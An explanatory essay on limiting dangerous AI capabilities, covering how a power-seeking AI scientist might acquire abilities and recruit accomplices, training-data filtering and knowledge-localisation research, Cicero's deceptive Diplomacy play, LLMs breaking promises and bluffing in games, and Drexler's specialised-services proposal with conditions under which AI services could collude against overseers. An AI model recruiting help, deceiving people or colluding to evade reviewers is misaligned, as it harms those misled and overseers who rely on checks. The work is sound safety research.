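Money and persuasion are the most useful things to have, since each can supply nearly all the other abilities. Hacking can supply money and blackmail material. Scientific research takes longer to turn into money. A discovery can be worth a great deal, but drug companies usually pay only a small part of the price up front. 虎嗅网 cites a deal between AstraZeneca and the Chinese company CSPC that could be worth $5.33 billion, of which AstraZeneca paid $110 million up front. Even the smaller sum would buy a lot of help, but the AI scientist would first have to own the discovery, which would normally belong to its employer.

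AI research is an exception among the sciences because a system that specialises in it might not remain a specialist. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes how a system with strong AI research skills might build social skills for itself. It would also need computing power and data to do this.

Working around a missing ability usually has drawbacks that having the ability would not. Suppose an AI scientist needs three accomplices and writes to strangers one at a time. Each has a 5 per cent chance of accepting and a 10 per cent chance of reporting the message, and otherwise ignores it. The chance that someone accepts before anyone reports it is 5 / (5 + 10), or one in three, so the chance of recruiting all three is about 4 per cent. If the scientist were persuasive enough to reduce the chance of a report to 1 per cent, the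 chance of recruiting all three would be about 58 per cent. An AI that lacks persuasion can therefore be able to recruit people in principle and still be very likely to fail.

Planning and judgement are the hardest abilities to replace, because a system needs them to find help and to tell whether it is any good. Carlsmith's scientist can plan and understands power, and money could buy several of the abilities it lacks. By this reasoning, AlphaFold is much safer than the proposed scientist, because it could not make use of a hired hacker.

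Developers are unlikely to give up planning, which Carlsmith considers very useful for running scientific experiments. He suggests a compromise in which a system has broad skills but plans with an understanding of power only on a narrow range of inputs. An employer can also block many of the replacements for hacking and persuasion by giving the AI scientist no money and no way to contact anyone outside the laboratory. These limits hold better against a scientist that cannot hack or persuade, so it makes sense to leave those abilities out, even though a scientist with money could pay for both.

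## Models trained without dangerous knowledge

A developer could also train a general model but leave out only the knowledge behind a particular danger. Most public attempts concern biology and medicine, and they use two main methods. Data filtering deletes the relevant text before training. Knowledge localisation keeps the text but steers what the model learns from it into a small set of weights, which the developer can then delete.

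### Deleting the text before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered.

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for technical terms that another language model had picked out of about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. More than 91 per cent of documents passed this check and went straight into the training text. A small classifier then checked documents containing two or more of the terms and rejected those it rated hazardous. The whole process took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training. For their strictest model, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted every document that failed the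 first check, which was about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training.

The researchers measured the effect with a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones. Because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version that never shows the model the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and showed no decline in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

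Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, so the researchers also tested whether the filtered models would stay ignorant. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Even further training on harmless, unrelated text undid the added safeguards, but it did not change the filtered models' scores.

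This is still less than a thousandth of the training the models had already received, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that continuing for longer would cost little. They think good data would be harder to obtain than computing power, because the question set and its documents cost more than $200,000 to produce even though they are fairly harmless.

Filtering sometimes works less well. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell only from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss in general knowledge, prose or code.

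Dangerous knowledge is difficult to filter out because facts turn up in otherwise harmless documents. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned some French from phrases quoted on English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. Token filtering had a greater effect on larger models, and it slightly reduced performance in biology.

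### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

Filters also make mistakes. O'Brien's classifier could catch 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but more than half of those it flagged were harmless. Knowledge localisation is meant to tolerate such errors. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of every layer in a model for biology and trained the model according to each document's label:

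- On text labelled as biology, the model used all its weights to predict the next word, but only the reserved weights changed.
- On text labelled as something else, the researchers switched the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learned to manage without them.
- On unlabelled text, the model trained in the normal way.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The method can still work when labels are missing because the reserved weights soon specialise in the chosen subject, and unlabelled text on that subject then mostly changes those weights too. The researchers measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run with 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, the rest of the model learned only as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million tokens.

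They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and compared it with two filtered models. A weak filter removed only articles classified as biology, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general performance, the model with localised knowledge was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also retained more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strictly filtered model. However, it learned everything else about 6 per cent more slowly.

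| Method | Steps of further training needed to regain biology |
|---|---|
| Knowledge localisation | 350 |
| Strict filtering | 350 |
| Weak filtering | 325 |
| Unlearning after ordinary training | 50 |

The main advantage over filtering is therefore that the model keeps more of the related knowledge. The removed knowledge is about equally hard to restore with either method.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, so one training run gave 16 combinations of knowledge. With filtering, each combination would need its own training run. When half of the training text had no labels, a model without its modules was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60 per cent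 of the way through training. A model trained on filtered text matched an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through, because it still learned those subjects from the unlabelled half.

Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects, but Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at those subjects than smaller ones. Removal therefore does not hold the ability below a fixed level as models grow.

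Suppressing the knowledge during training can make it even harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text but, at every fiftieth step, used some of it to train the model to predict medical text worse. A model with 113 million parameters then needed three times as much further training to regain the medical knowledge of an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. A model with about a billion parameters needed 20 times as much, though this was still only 2 million tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the original training.

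All these models are small by the standards of 2026. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports the largest experiment with localisation, using models with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning. But it steered unwanted behaviour into extra weights attached to a model that had already finished its broad training, so it doesn't show whether a developer could keep a subject out of a model of that size from the start.

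### What developers do

Some developers filter dangerous knowledge out of their training text. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI removed hazardous biosecurity text from the training data of its open-weights model, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o, and that companies disclose few details of such work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead describes filters for personal information and sexual content, and leaves detecting individual harms for later. Removable modules are still experimental. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used them in any product and is unsure whether it ever will.

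Developers block abilities more often than they remove them. Anthropic (2026) released one model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 has added safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, but its weights still contain the knowledge.

### Removing facts and removing skills

Most of the facts that these experiments removed would be of little use to an employer. The result of a particular virology experiment appears in few documents, and a model can't work it out from general knowledge, so a model trained without those documents won't know it. Persuasion, planning and programming, however, are skills that a model can learn from many kinds of text and apply to cases it has never seen.

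Persuasion shows the difference most clearly, because people try to change each other's minds in novels, advertisements, court reports, product reviews and office emails. Suppose 30 per cent of a 550-billion-token training set helps to teach persuasion. A perfect filter would delete 165 billion tokens, including much of what the model needs for writing and customer service. A filter that missed 2 per cent of this text would leave 3.3 billion tokens, more than ten times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to restore the removed biology. The model could also work out much about persuasion from its general understanding of what people want.

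Planning is even harder to isolate, because almost any account of how someone got something done includes planning. A model that could not plan would also be useless for most long tasks.

Code is easy to recognise, so a developer could delete it, but few would give up the customers who use models for programming. Deleting Roland's Lisp module made the model worse at predicting Lisp code, but that is closer to losing a notation than to losing the ability to program, because the model still learned other programming languages from its general training text. The cybersecurity module learned from research papers, and its test measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could attack a network. A model that programs well might rediscover some of the missing techniques by experiment, as AISI saw the two Astra models do on Zero Energy.

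Labelling the text is also a problem. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier detects text about a subject, whereas a developer wants to remove whatever improves a dangerous ability. The two largely coincide for medicine but may not for planning, because a chess manual or a cookbook could improve planning without being about it. Localisation can work with missing labels, but it still requires a boundary between what to remove and what to keep. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible for any method to separate capabilities that overlap heavily, a problem that Michaud and colleagues encountered in much smaller networks.

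Earlier researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which require no precise knowledge. This hypothesis does not strictly cover persuasion and planning, which are abilities rather than tendencies. But they also depend little on precise facts, and text that teaches them appears throughout the training data, so the same reasoning suggests that filtering would fail to remove them.

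Anthropic's recent models offer some evidence about limiting a dangerous skill, in this case hacking. ITPro reports that the company experimented with reducing Claude Opus 4.7's hacking ability during training. Anthropic also avoided training Claude Opus 5 directly on offensive hacking. According to SecurityWeek, Opus 5 found software flaws nearly as well as Mythos 5 but was considerably worse at turning them into working attacks. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5* reports that the model's hacking scores still rose through general improvement. Anthropic likewise thinks that whatever hacking skill Claude Sonnet 5 has "likely emerges from its general capabilities".

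This pattern makes sense if part of a skill is shared with other skills and part is specialised. Good programmers have to find flaws in code, so that ability improved along with ordinary programming, while the ability to write attacks lagged behind. The comparison is not a controlled experiment. Opus 5 is a cheaper model than Mythos 5, and other differences between them may explain some of the gap.

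A few of the abilities relevant to loss of control depend more on facts. For example, a model can evade oversight more easily if it knows how developers test and monitor AI systems. Chen, Tucker and colleagues suggest removing papers that describe effective ways for AI systems to deceive or sabotage from training data, and Rathi and Radford suggest removing material on monitoring and on tests disguised as real situations. Neither group tested its suggestion, but filtering has a better chance here than with persuasion because most customers would not miss the material.

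### Supplying what the weights lack

Even if a fact is absent from a model's weights, the model may still have access to it during a task. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models performed well when they had the abstract. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the processing of hazardous text made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no defence held when the researchers combined text in the prompt with further training. Shilov and colleagues expect localisation to have the same weakness.

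A search engine, a company database, a user or another AI agent could supply the missing text. A model possesses an ability if it can use it in some suitable set-up, so a filtered model with a good search tool may possess an ability that its weights alone do not support. *Position* (2026) makes the same qualification, that a model cannot produce information missing from its training unless later training or the context provides it.

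The open-book test was easy, though, because the researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert could answer them immediately from the abstract. Finding one answer in one paragraph is much simpler than running a project that depends on hundreds of papers, some of them wrong, and on an expert's sense of which to trust. A model without background knowledge might even fail to identify what to search for. Rathi and Radford nevertheless warn that sufficiently capable models may learn a removed subject from a few examples in a prompt, which would make filtering less effective at large scale, even though it improves with scale among smaller models.

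O'Brien and colleagues also argue that where a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. This is a reasonable reply about misuse by people, but it does not address the risk from an AI agent pursuing its own goal, because the agent is then the one that needs the information.

Skills are harder than facts to supply as text. A model that has read a book on negotiation still has to work out how to respond to the other side's latest offer. Without the skill, it would need good examples to learn from during the episode, or someone else to negotiate for it. Skills are also hard to remove from a model, whereas facts are comparatively easy to keep out of the weights, though a document can restore them for an episode.

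### Whether one missing component is enough

Defenders of filtering can reply that a model does not have to lose every dangerous ability, because a plan that needs several components fails if one is missing. O'Brien argues that a model deeply ignorant of a subject is unlikely to be much help with it, even with all its refusals removed. Stephen Casper, a co-author, said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities".

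Even partly removing an ability can greatly reduce a plan's chance of success. Suppose a plan needs four abilities once each, and a model succeeds at each 90 per cent of the time. If the chances are independent, the plan works 66 per cent of the time. Reducing one ability to 10 per cent lowers the plan's chance to about 7 per cent, but if a search tool then raises that ability to 80 per cent, the plan's chance returns to 58 per cent. The benefit therefore depends on preventing the model from regaining the ability during an episode, as well as on removing it from the weights.

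A developer that runs the model on its own computers can limit which databases an agent may search, and give only approved users access to sensitive ones. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge is also easier to monitor, because it has to look up facts it would otherwise know. Rathi and Radford expect that it would also have to reason at length about a subject it wasn't taught, which would give monitoring software more to detect. Neither advantage applies once the weights are public, because whoever runs the model then chooses its tools and monitoring.

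The reply also holds only if there is a component that every route needs. Specialised knowledge of biology is plausibly such a component for a biological weapon, but no single body of facts seems to be necessary for gaining power over people. An agent ignorant of virology could still raise money, recruit supporters or break into computers. Planning comes closest to being necessary for every route, but filtering is less likely to remove it from a useful general model than any other component.

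## Cicero, a Diplomacy player built from separate parts

A developer could keep an ability in a separate model with its own weights instead of removing it. A system that plans but cannot talk seems safer than one that does both, as long as nobody connects it to a system that talks. In 2022 the technology company Meta deliberately connected a part that planned to a part that wrote messages. The resulting program, Cicero, played Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest.

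In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power and compete for 34 supply centres on a map, and whoever controls 18 wins. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once. A unit can support another player's unit, so allies can take ground that neither could take alone. Promises are not binding and only one player can win outright, so alliances tend to break.

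### How the parts worked together

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Cicero's dialogue model as a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on internet text and then on nearly 13 million messages people had sent in online games. The planning engine learned how good each position was by playing against itself, without any messages.

Cicero began each turn by predicting the other players' moves. A model of human play read the board and Cicero's conversation with a player, then estimated how likely a person would be to make each move. Imitation alone was unreliable, because such a model can learn accidental connections between words and moves. The planner therefore assumed that each player wants to do well but also tends to act as people usually do. In its calculation, a player chooses the probabilities of the possible moves so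 as to maximise

expected value − λ × distance from the human prediction.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and λ determines how closely the player follows the human prediction. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the probability of a move is then proportional to

(its probability in the human prediction) × e^(value / λ).

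Suppose England has promised France peace. Based on the conversation alone, England is 80 per cent likely to keep the promise and 20 per cent likely to attack, but attacking would be worth 0.1 more to England. The predicted chance of an attack rises to only 22 per cent if λ is 1, but to 40 per cent if λ is 0.1 and 97 per cent if λ is 0.02. Cicero could thus give less weight to a promise that another player would gain by breaking, without having to judge whether the message was sincere. The planner repeated the calculation for the players until their predicted moves were consistent with one another.

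Cicero then chose the move with the highest expected value against these predictions, with a small bonus for moves that fitted what it had said. It replanned whenever it sent or received a message. In one example, Cicero, playing France, proposed a truce to England, and its move depended on the reply. If England agreed, Cicero predicted that England would retreat and withdrew its fleet. If England replied angrily, Cicero predicted an attack and attacked. If England agreed but asked France to leave two territories empty, Cicero withdrew the fleet and kept its armies where they were.

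The planner then passed the plan to the dialogue model as an "intent", a line of text listing orders for Cicero and for the player it was addressing. For the other player, the planner chose the plausible move that would help Cicero most. If the intent showed Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the dialogue model might write a message asking for that support.

The dialogue model had to learn to follow intents. People do not attach their plans to their messages, so the researchers trained another model to infer which moves each message implied and added those moves to the dialogue model's training data. During play, the planner supplied the moves instead.

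Finally, Cicero generated several messages and filtered them. A set of 16 classifiers looked for nonsense and caught 83 per cent of it in a small test. A second filter rejected messages that contradicted the intent, though it missed about a third of them. Another estimated how each message would affect the other players' moves and rejected any that would leave Cicero worse off, such as a warning to a player it was about to attack.

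### Forty games and a dispute about honesty

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who did not know they were playing an AI. It scored 25.8 per cent on average, against 12.4 per cent for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game. Negotiations lasted only five minutes a turn, which Bakhtin and colleagues suspect helped to hide Cicero's mistakes.

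They also reported that controlling the dialogue through the planner had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined records of the games and disagreed. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. Cicero then promised to defend England there and, once England believed this, told Germany that they could attack. In another game, Cicero stopped playing for ten minutes because of a technical fault, then said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

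Cicero was designed to be honest in a narrower sense, with messages that matched the moves it planned for the current turn. It could still change those moves after the next message. The planned moves for later turns came from a model that imitated people, who often lie in Diplomacy. Park and colleagues point out that a change of plan can't explain the North Sea promise, because Cicero had already agreed to the attack. The promise may have come from the imitated later moves, or the filter may have missed it.

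*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account of another pattern from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero. When Cicero planned to betray someone, the dialogue model wrote honest messages about the plan, and the filter rejected all of them because they would have hurt Cicero's position, so Cicero sent nothing. If it still planned to work with the player, it often apologised the next turn for not having seen their message in time. Players often accepted this as an honest mistake and continued to cooperate.

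Meta had not designed any part of Cicero to do this. The planner could not write messages, the dialogue model did not choose whom to betray, and the filter only compared expected values. The excuse probably came from human games, where players say such things after a silence. Testing each part separately would probably not have revealed that together they would mislead people this way.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often Cicero broke its word in 24 further games, using software to compare what players said they would do with what they did. Cicero broke a commitment to a person in 0.76 per cent of its messages, while people did so in 1.5 per cent of their messages to each other. Yet people suspected that 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. Only about half of the broken commitments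 the software flagged were real, and it could not detect strategic silence. Cicero probably lied less than its opponents did, but Park and colleagues are right that it deceived some of them.

### What each half could do alone

Bakhtin and colleagues tested the dialogue model without the planner's intents. Diplomacy experts rated messages for 126 situations, before any filtering.

| What the dialogue model received | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality |
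|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

The dialogue model could therefore write plausible messages by itself, but it was more likely to propose actions Cicero did not intend to take. The test did not cover choosing moves, because the planner always chose them.

The planner could do much more alone. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent ordinary messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. Players sending the best kind of message gained only 0.2 more supply centres than those sending random messages, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. By comparison, players gained 2.8 more centres when they played France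 instead of Russia.

Copies of Cicero may respond to messages differently from people, so this does not show that Cicero could have beaten people without messages. Negotiation seems to matter among people. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found that players who discussed moves, built rapport or gave reasons tended to gain more supply centres. The correlations were modest, at most 0.24, and players in a strong position may simply find it easier to negotiate.

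Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games with people, but they held 99 of the 168 places, so about 14 wins would be expected if everyone played equally well. People were clearly better at persuasion, succeeding in 21 per cent of their attempts to change another person's move, compared with 11 per cent for Cicero.

A planner can also influence people without words. Meta built another program, Diplodocus, for a version of Diplomacy that forbids messages. Zijlstra recalls a game in which Diplodocus invaded his territory, then repeatedly supported his units when this had no tactical use. He took this as an offer of friendship and lowered his defences, and Diplodocus then attacked. So leaving out Cicero's dialogue model would not have removed every means of deception.

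### Four parts of an agent

One account of agency divides it into goals, situational awareness, planning capacity and implementation capacity. A single person usually has all four, but they can be separated. For example, a patient who follows a doctor's treatment plan supplies the goal and acts on the plan, while the doctor supplies most of the understanding and planning. The table shows where each feature was in Cicero.

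| Feature | Meaning | Where it was in Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | What the agent acts to bring about | The model that valued positions, based on the game's scoring |
| Situational awareness | Understanding of what matters to the goals | The game software, which supplied the board, and the model that predicted people's moves |
| Planning capacity | Choosing actions that serve the goals | The planning algorithm |
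| Implementation capacity | Being able to act | The orders sent to the game, and the dialogue model, which could get other players to move their units |

The parts' abilities overlapped somewhat. For instance, the dialogue model also read the board, so it had some situational awareness. But no single part could have won by negotiating, and the dialogue model could serve the planner's goal without having one of its own. In principle, Meta could have changed what Cicero was trying to achieve by replacing the model that assigned values to positions, without retraining the dialogue model.

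Separating the parts also limited what they could share. An intent listed only moves, so the planner could not control when the dialogue model asked a question, explained a decision or revealed a secret. The researchers considered richer intents but found them harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to choose. The planner also accounted only for a message's effect on the current turn, not its effect on trust later in the game.

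### General models at the same game

By 2025, general language models could play the full game without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that describes the board in text, including the nearest enemies and supply centres, and lists possible moves. The same model negotiates, plans, gives orders, keeps a private diary and rates each other power on a scale from enemy to ally.

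The model still had to pass information between tasks, even though it used the same weights for all of them. The instructions told the model that it would not see the full negotiations when it chose its moves, so it had to write itself a summary of its agreements and whether it meant to keep them. This summary served some of the same purposes as Cicero's intents, but it was in ordinary language, which can also express reasons and doubts.

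Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open-weights model. Its score combined years survived, supply centres held and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2 and Kimi-K2 40.6, while Gemma 3 12B, the lowest of the 12 models in the published ranking, averaged 29.4. The difference between the highest and lowest scores is equivalent to about 12 supply centres. The opponents were too weak for these results to show whether o3 would beat Cicero or a good human player. The game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid.

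Prompts had a large effect. Smaller models often left their units where they were, so Duffy and colleagues wrote instructions that urged attacks and gave examples of supporting moves. With these, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three. The model already had enough skill to win, but it used that skill well only with the new prompt.

The models also made and broke many promises. Duffy and colleagues used another language model to compare promises with moves in eight games for each of four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51 per cent. Models most often broke promises to support another player, at rates of 66 to 76 per cent, compared with 10 to 30 per cent for promises to stay out of a conflict. Some of these failures may have been due to incompetence, since models often gave invalid orders when they tried to support a unit. The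 rates can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76 per cent, which is a share of all messages.

Other behaviour is harder to explain as a mistake. In one game, Kimi-K2 threatened Italy, played by Devstral-Small, until Italy gave in, and then invaded anyway. Against o3, Kimi-K2 gave up a defensible city for a ceasefire and soon lost the rest of its territory.

Negotiating did not always help a strong planner. Without messages, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2, but with messages it led by only 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take its allies' territory. If so, the ability to negotiate interfered with o3's use of its planning ability.

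Newer general models combine planning and deception in other games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis and signalled intentions they did not mean to follow. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026), models played Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret team has to mislead everyone else. The models coordinated elaborate bluffs, though Patel also saw weaknesses in their long-term strategy.

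### What the connection did, and what the game supplied

Cicero shows that abilities can serve one goal without sharing one set of weights. It used conversations to predict moves and wrote messages based on its plans, and its filters selected which messages to send according to the planner's goal. This is close to joint exercise, but in a system of several models rather than a single model.

The researchers had to connect Cicero's parts deliberately. They decided what information the planner should pass to the dialogue model, labeled millions of messages so that the dialogue model could use that information, and built filters for the remaining errors. Keeping abilities in separate models therefore offers some protection against accidental combination, but little against a developer who wants to combine them. General models have since made the connection easier to build because they can process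 a plan written in ordinary language.

Playing Diplomacy is also a much easier task than gaining power over people. The game supplied the goal, the rules and a list of possible moves, and Duffy's software gave general models the same help. Cicero's planner could learn the value of a position by playing against itself because a computer can simulate the whole game exactly. Nobody can simulate an election or a coup that exactly, and an agent in the real world would have to work out which actions are possible and whether they bring it closer to power.

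## Drexler's proposal for many specialised AI services

Meta connected Cicero's parts so they would pursue one goal together. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed connecting AI systems while leaving the goals and important choices to people. He calls this model Comprehensive AI Services.

A service is a task that an AI system performs for someone, such as translating a contract or designing a bridge. No service needs every ability, but the collection becomes general because some services develop new services. If a hospital wants software to read a new kind of scan, a development service defines the task, builds and tests a system, releases it, and improves it using experience from many hospitals. Writers on advanced AI had more often imagined a single agent that would teach itself this task and all others.

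Drexler intends "comprehensive" to cover as much as "general" does in "artificial general intelligence", so a complete set of services could do anything a generally intelligent agent could. Each component ability would belong to some service, but no single model would need to have them all. The proposal is an example of distribution, in which developers spread abilities or tasks over several AI systems instead of putting them in one. It allows agents with limited jobs, such as self-driving cars.

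### Building a factory with separate services

In 2023 Drexler described "open agencies", in which different AI systems propose, evaluate and carry out plans under human guidance. Building a factory is one of his examples, because it requires many skills over a long time. He thinks a single agent is fine for driving a car or playing a board game, which require fast decisions.

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), also by Drexler, divides such projects into proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing. A project to build a battery factory might proceed as follows (the figures are invented).

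1. The company tells a conversational service that it wants a factory that costs at most $400 million and opens within three years. Another service turns this into technical requirements.
2. Three planning services compete. Each generates and simulates thousands of designs, discards nearly all of them, and submits the best with a budget and a schedule.
3. Other services criticise the designs. One checks the structure, one checks the costs, and one looks for anything the factory does not need.
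4. An advisory service sets out the costs, benefits and risks of each design. The company's directors choose one, ask for changes or reject them all.
5. Several services carry out the plan in stages. One may spend up to $20 million on steel by June, another schedules the contractors, and a third programs the machines.
6. Monitoring services report on progress to the managers, who decide whether to release money for the next stage or revise the plan.

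If no existing service can inspect the new batteries, a development service builds one, and the company tests it before relying on it.

Large organisations already work much like the system Drexler proposes. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective from around the turn of 2026, he points out that people have sent spacecraft to the Moon although nobody understood the whole project.

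### Why a service should find it hard to gain power

A planning service that somehow acquired the aim of gaining power might add a large computer centre to its design so that it could run copies of itself there. The critic that looks for unnecessary equipment would have to miss or accept the centre, and the directors would have to choose the design over cheaper ones. Even then, the planner couldn't order the computers, because it can't directly use the other services' abilities, and the purchasing service has its own instructions and budget.

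Drexler also expects services with limited tasks to have little reason to seek power. An agent that has to maximise profit indefinitely can always use more money and influence, but a service that has to buy steel by June, and is penalised for every dollar it spends, has little use for either. Optimising the service harder should make it keep more strictly to buying steel, since anything else is wasted effort. This argument is about whether a service would seek power, whereas spending limits and separate roles restrict what it could do even if it did.

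The argument about disposition is incomplete, because extra resources can improve the chance of meeting even a limited goal. If developers score a service only on whether it delivers by June, and bribing a customs official raises the chance of that from 95 to 99 per cent, the service can expect a higher score with the bribe. To prevent this, developers have to think of the important costs and side effects in advance and include them in the score.

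The advisory service poses a particular risk because its job is to influence the directors. If developers score it on results, its expected score is the plan's value if adopted, multiplied by the probability that the directors adopt it. The service can then gain by using flattery or exaggeration to make adoption more likely. Drexler proposes scoring it only on how good a plan would be if adopted, so that making adoption more likely doesn't raise its score.

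Suppose a plan is worth $100 million, and the directors would adopt it 40 per cent of the time after an honest description and 90 per cent of the time after an exaggerated one. If the adviser is scored on results, the honest description scores an average of $40 million and the exaggerated one $90 million. Under the alternative, both score $100 million, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating. Drexler acknowledges that developers competing for customers may still do best with advice that is appealing but harmful.

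### The conditions under which collusion fails

These protections fail if the services secretly cooperate, as many people who worry about advanced AI assume very capable systems would. Drexler disagrees, and recalls that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, urged him around 1990 to publish his reasons. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates six pairs of conditions from the 2019 work. The last column applies them to the factory.

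| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many have to take part | Several planners and critics work on the designs |
| It succeeds even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | Any critic can report a problem to the directors |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | Their histories differ and their aims conflict | Developers train critics separately and reward them for finding faults |
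| Any two systems can communicate | Information passes through a few channels | Planners submit designs but cannot message critics |
| They decide repeatedly and see one another's actions | Each makes a single decision and sees little | Critics keep no memory of earlier reviews |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of the situation | Each critic learns only what its check requires |

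Repetition matters because a critic that stays silent today could receive a favour later, but it could not keep track of such a bargain without memory. Drexler argues that developers have ordinary reasons to create most of the conditions in the middle column. For example, a company that wants a good factory would ask for competing designs and independent reviews even if it were not worried about collusion.

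The benefit of several critics depends on how independent they are. Suppose each of ten critics has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a dishonest design. If they judge independently, the design gets past all ten about 11 per cent of the time (0.8 to the power of 10). If they always reach the same verdict, it gets past them 80 per cent of the time, the same as with one critic.

A common objection is that these obstacles may not stop systems much cleverer than the people who set them up. If twenty such systems would all do better by cooperating against people than by exposing one another, they might find a way to cooperate that nobody foresaw. They might not need to exchange messages if each could predict that the others would cooperate.

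Drexler replies that he claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails does not refute him. This is logically correct, but developers need to know which arrangements work, and this is hard to test on systems cleverer than the tester. His conditions are also most convincing for the systems he drew them up for, which only answer questions. An AI critic can work without memory or an internet connection, but the conditions are harder to apply to a service that buys steel, because it has to remember its orders and write to suppliers.

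### Competition from integrated agents

Richard Ngo raised a different objection in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). He argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. A service that can plan a whole factory already needs knowledge of money, suppliers and the people who approve plans. Splitting its work among narrower services would make each one safer but leave more work to combine their results. According to *Decomposing Agency*, parts that developed together should work better than an arbitrary mixture, though it is hard to estimate how much better.

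The writer Gwern Branwen has argued that agents will outcompete tools partly because an agent can improve its own thinking. Defenders of the services model point out that some services can improve others, so this kind of improvement doesn't require an agent. Drexler adds that a unified agent only looks simpler than a set of services, because it would still have to do jobs such as designing a factory, estimating the cost and checking the result.

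Waiting for human decisions need not be a serious disadvantage on large projects either. If the directors made 20 decisions during the three-year factory project and each delayed it by three days, the project would take about 5 per cent longer. Drexler expects leaders to keep such strategic choices, because an AI system that makes excellent decisions can offer them excellent options instead. He accepts that people are too slow for missile defence and high-frequency trading, where competition favours giving AI direct control.

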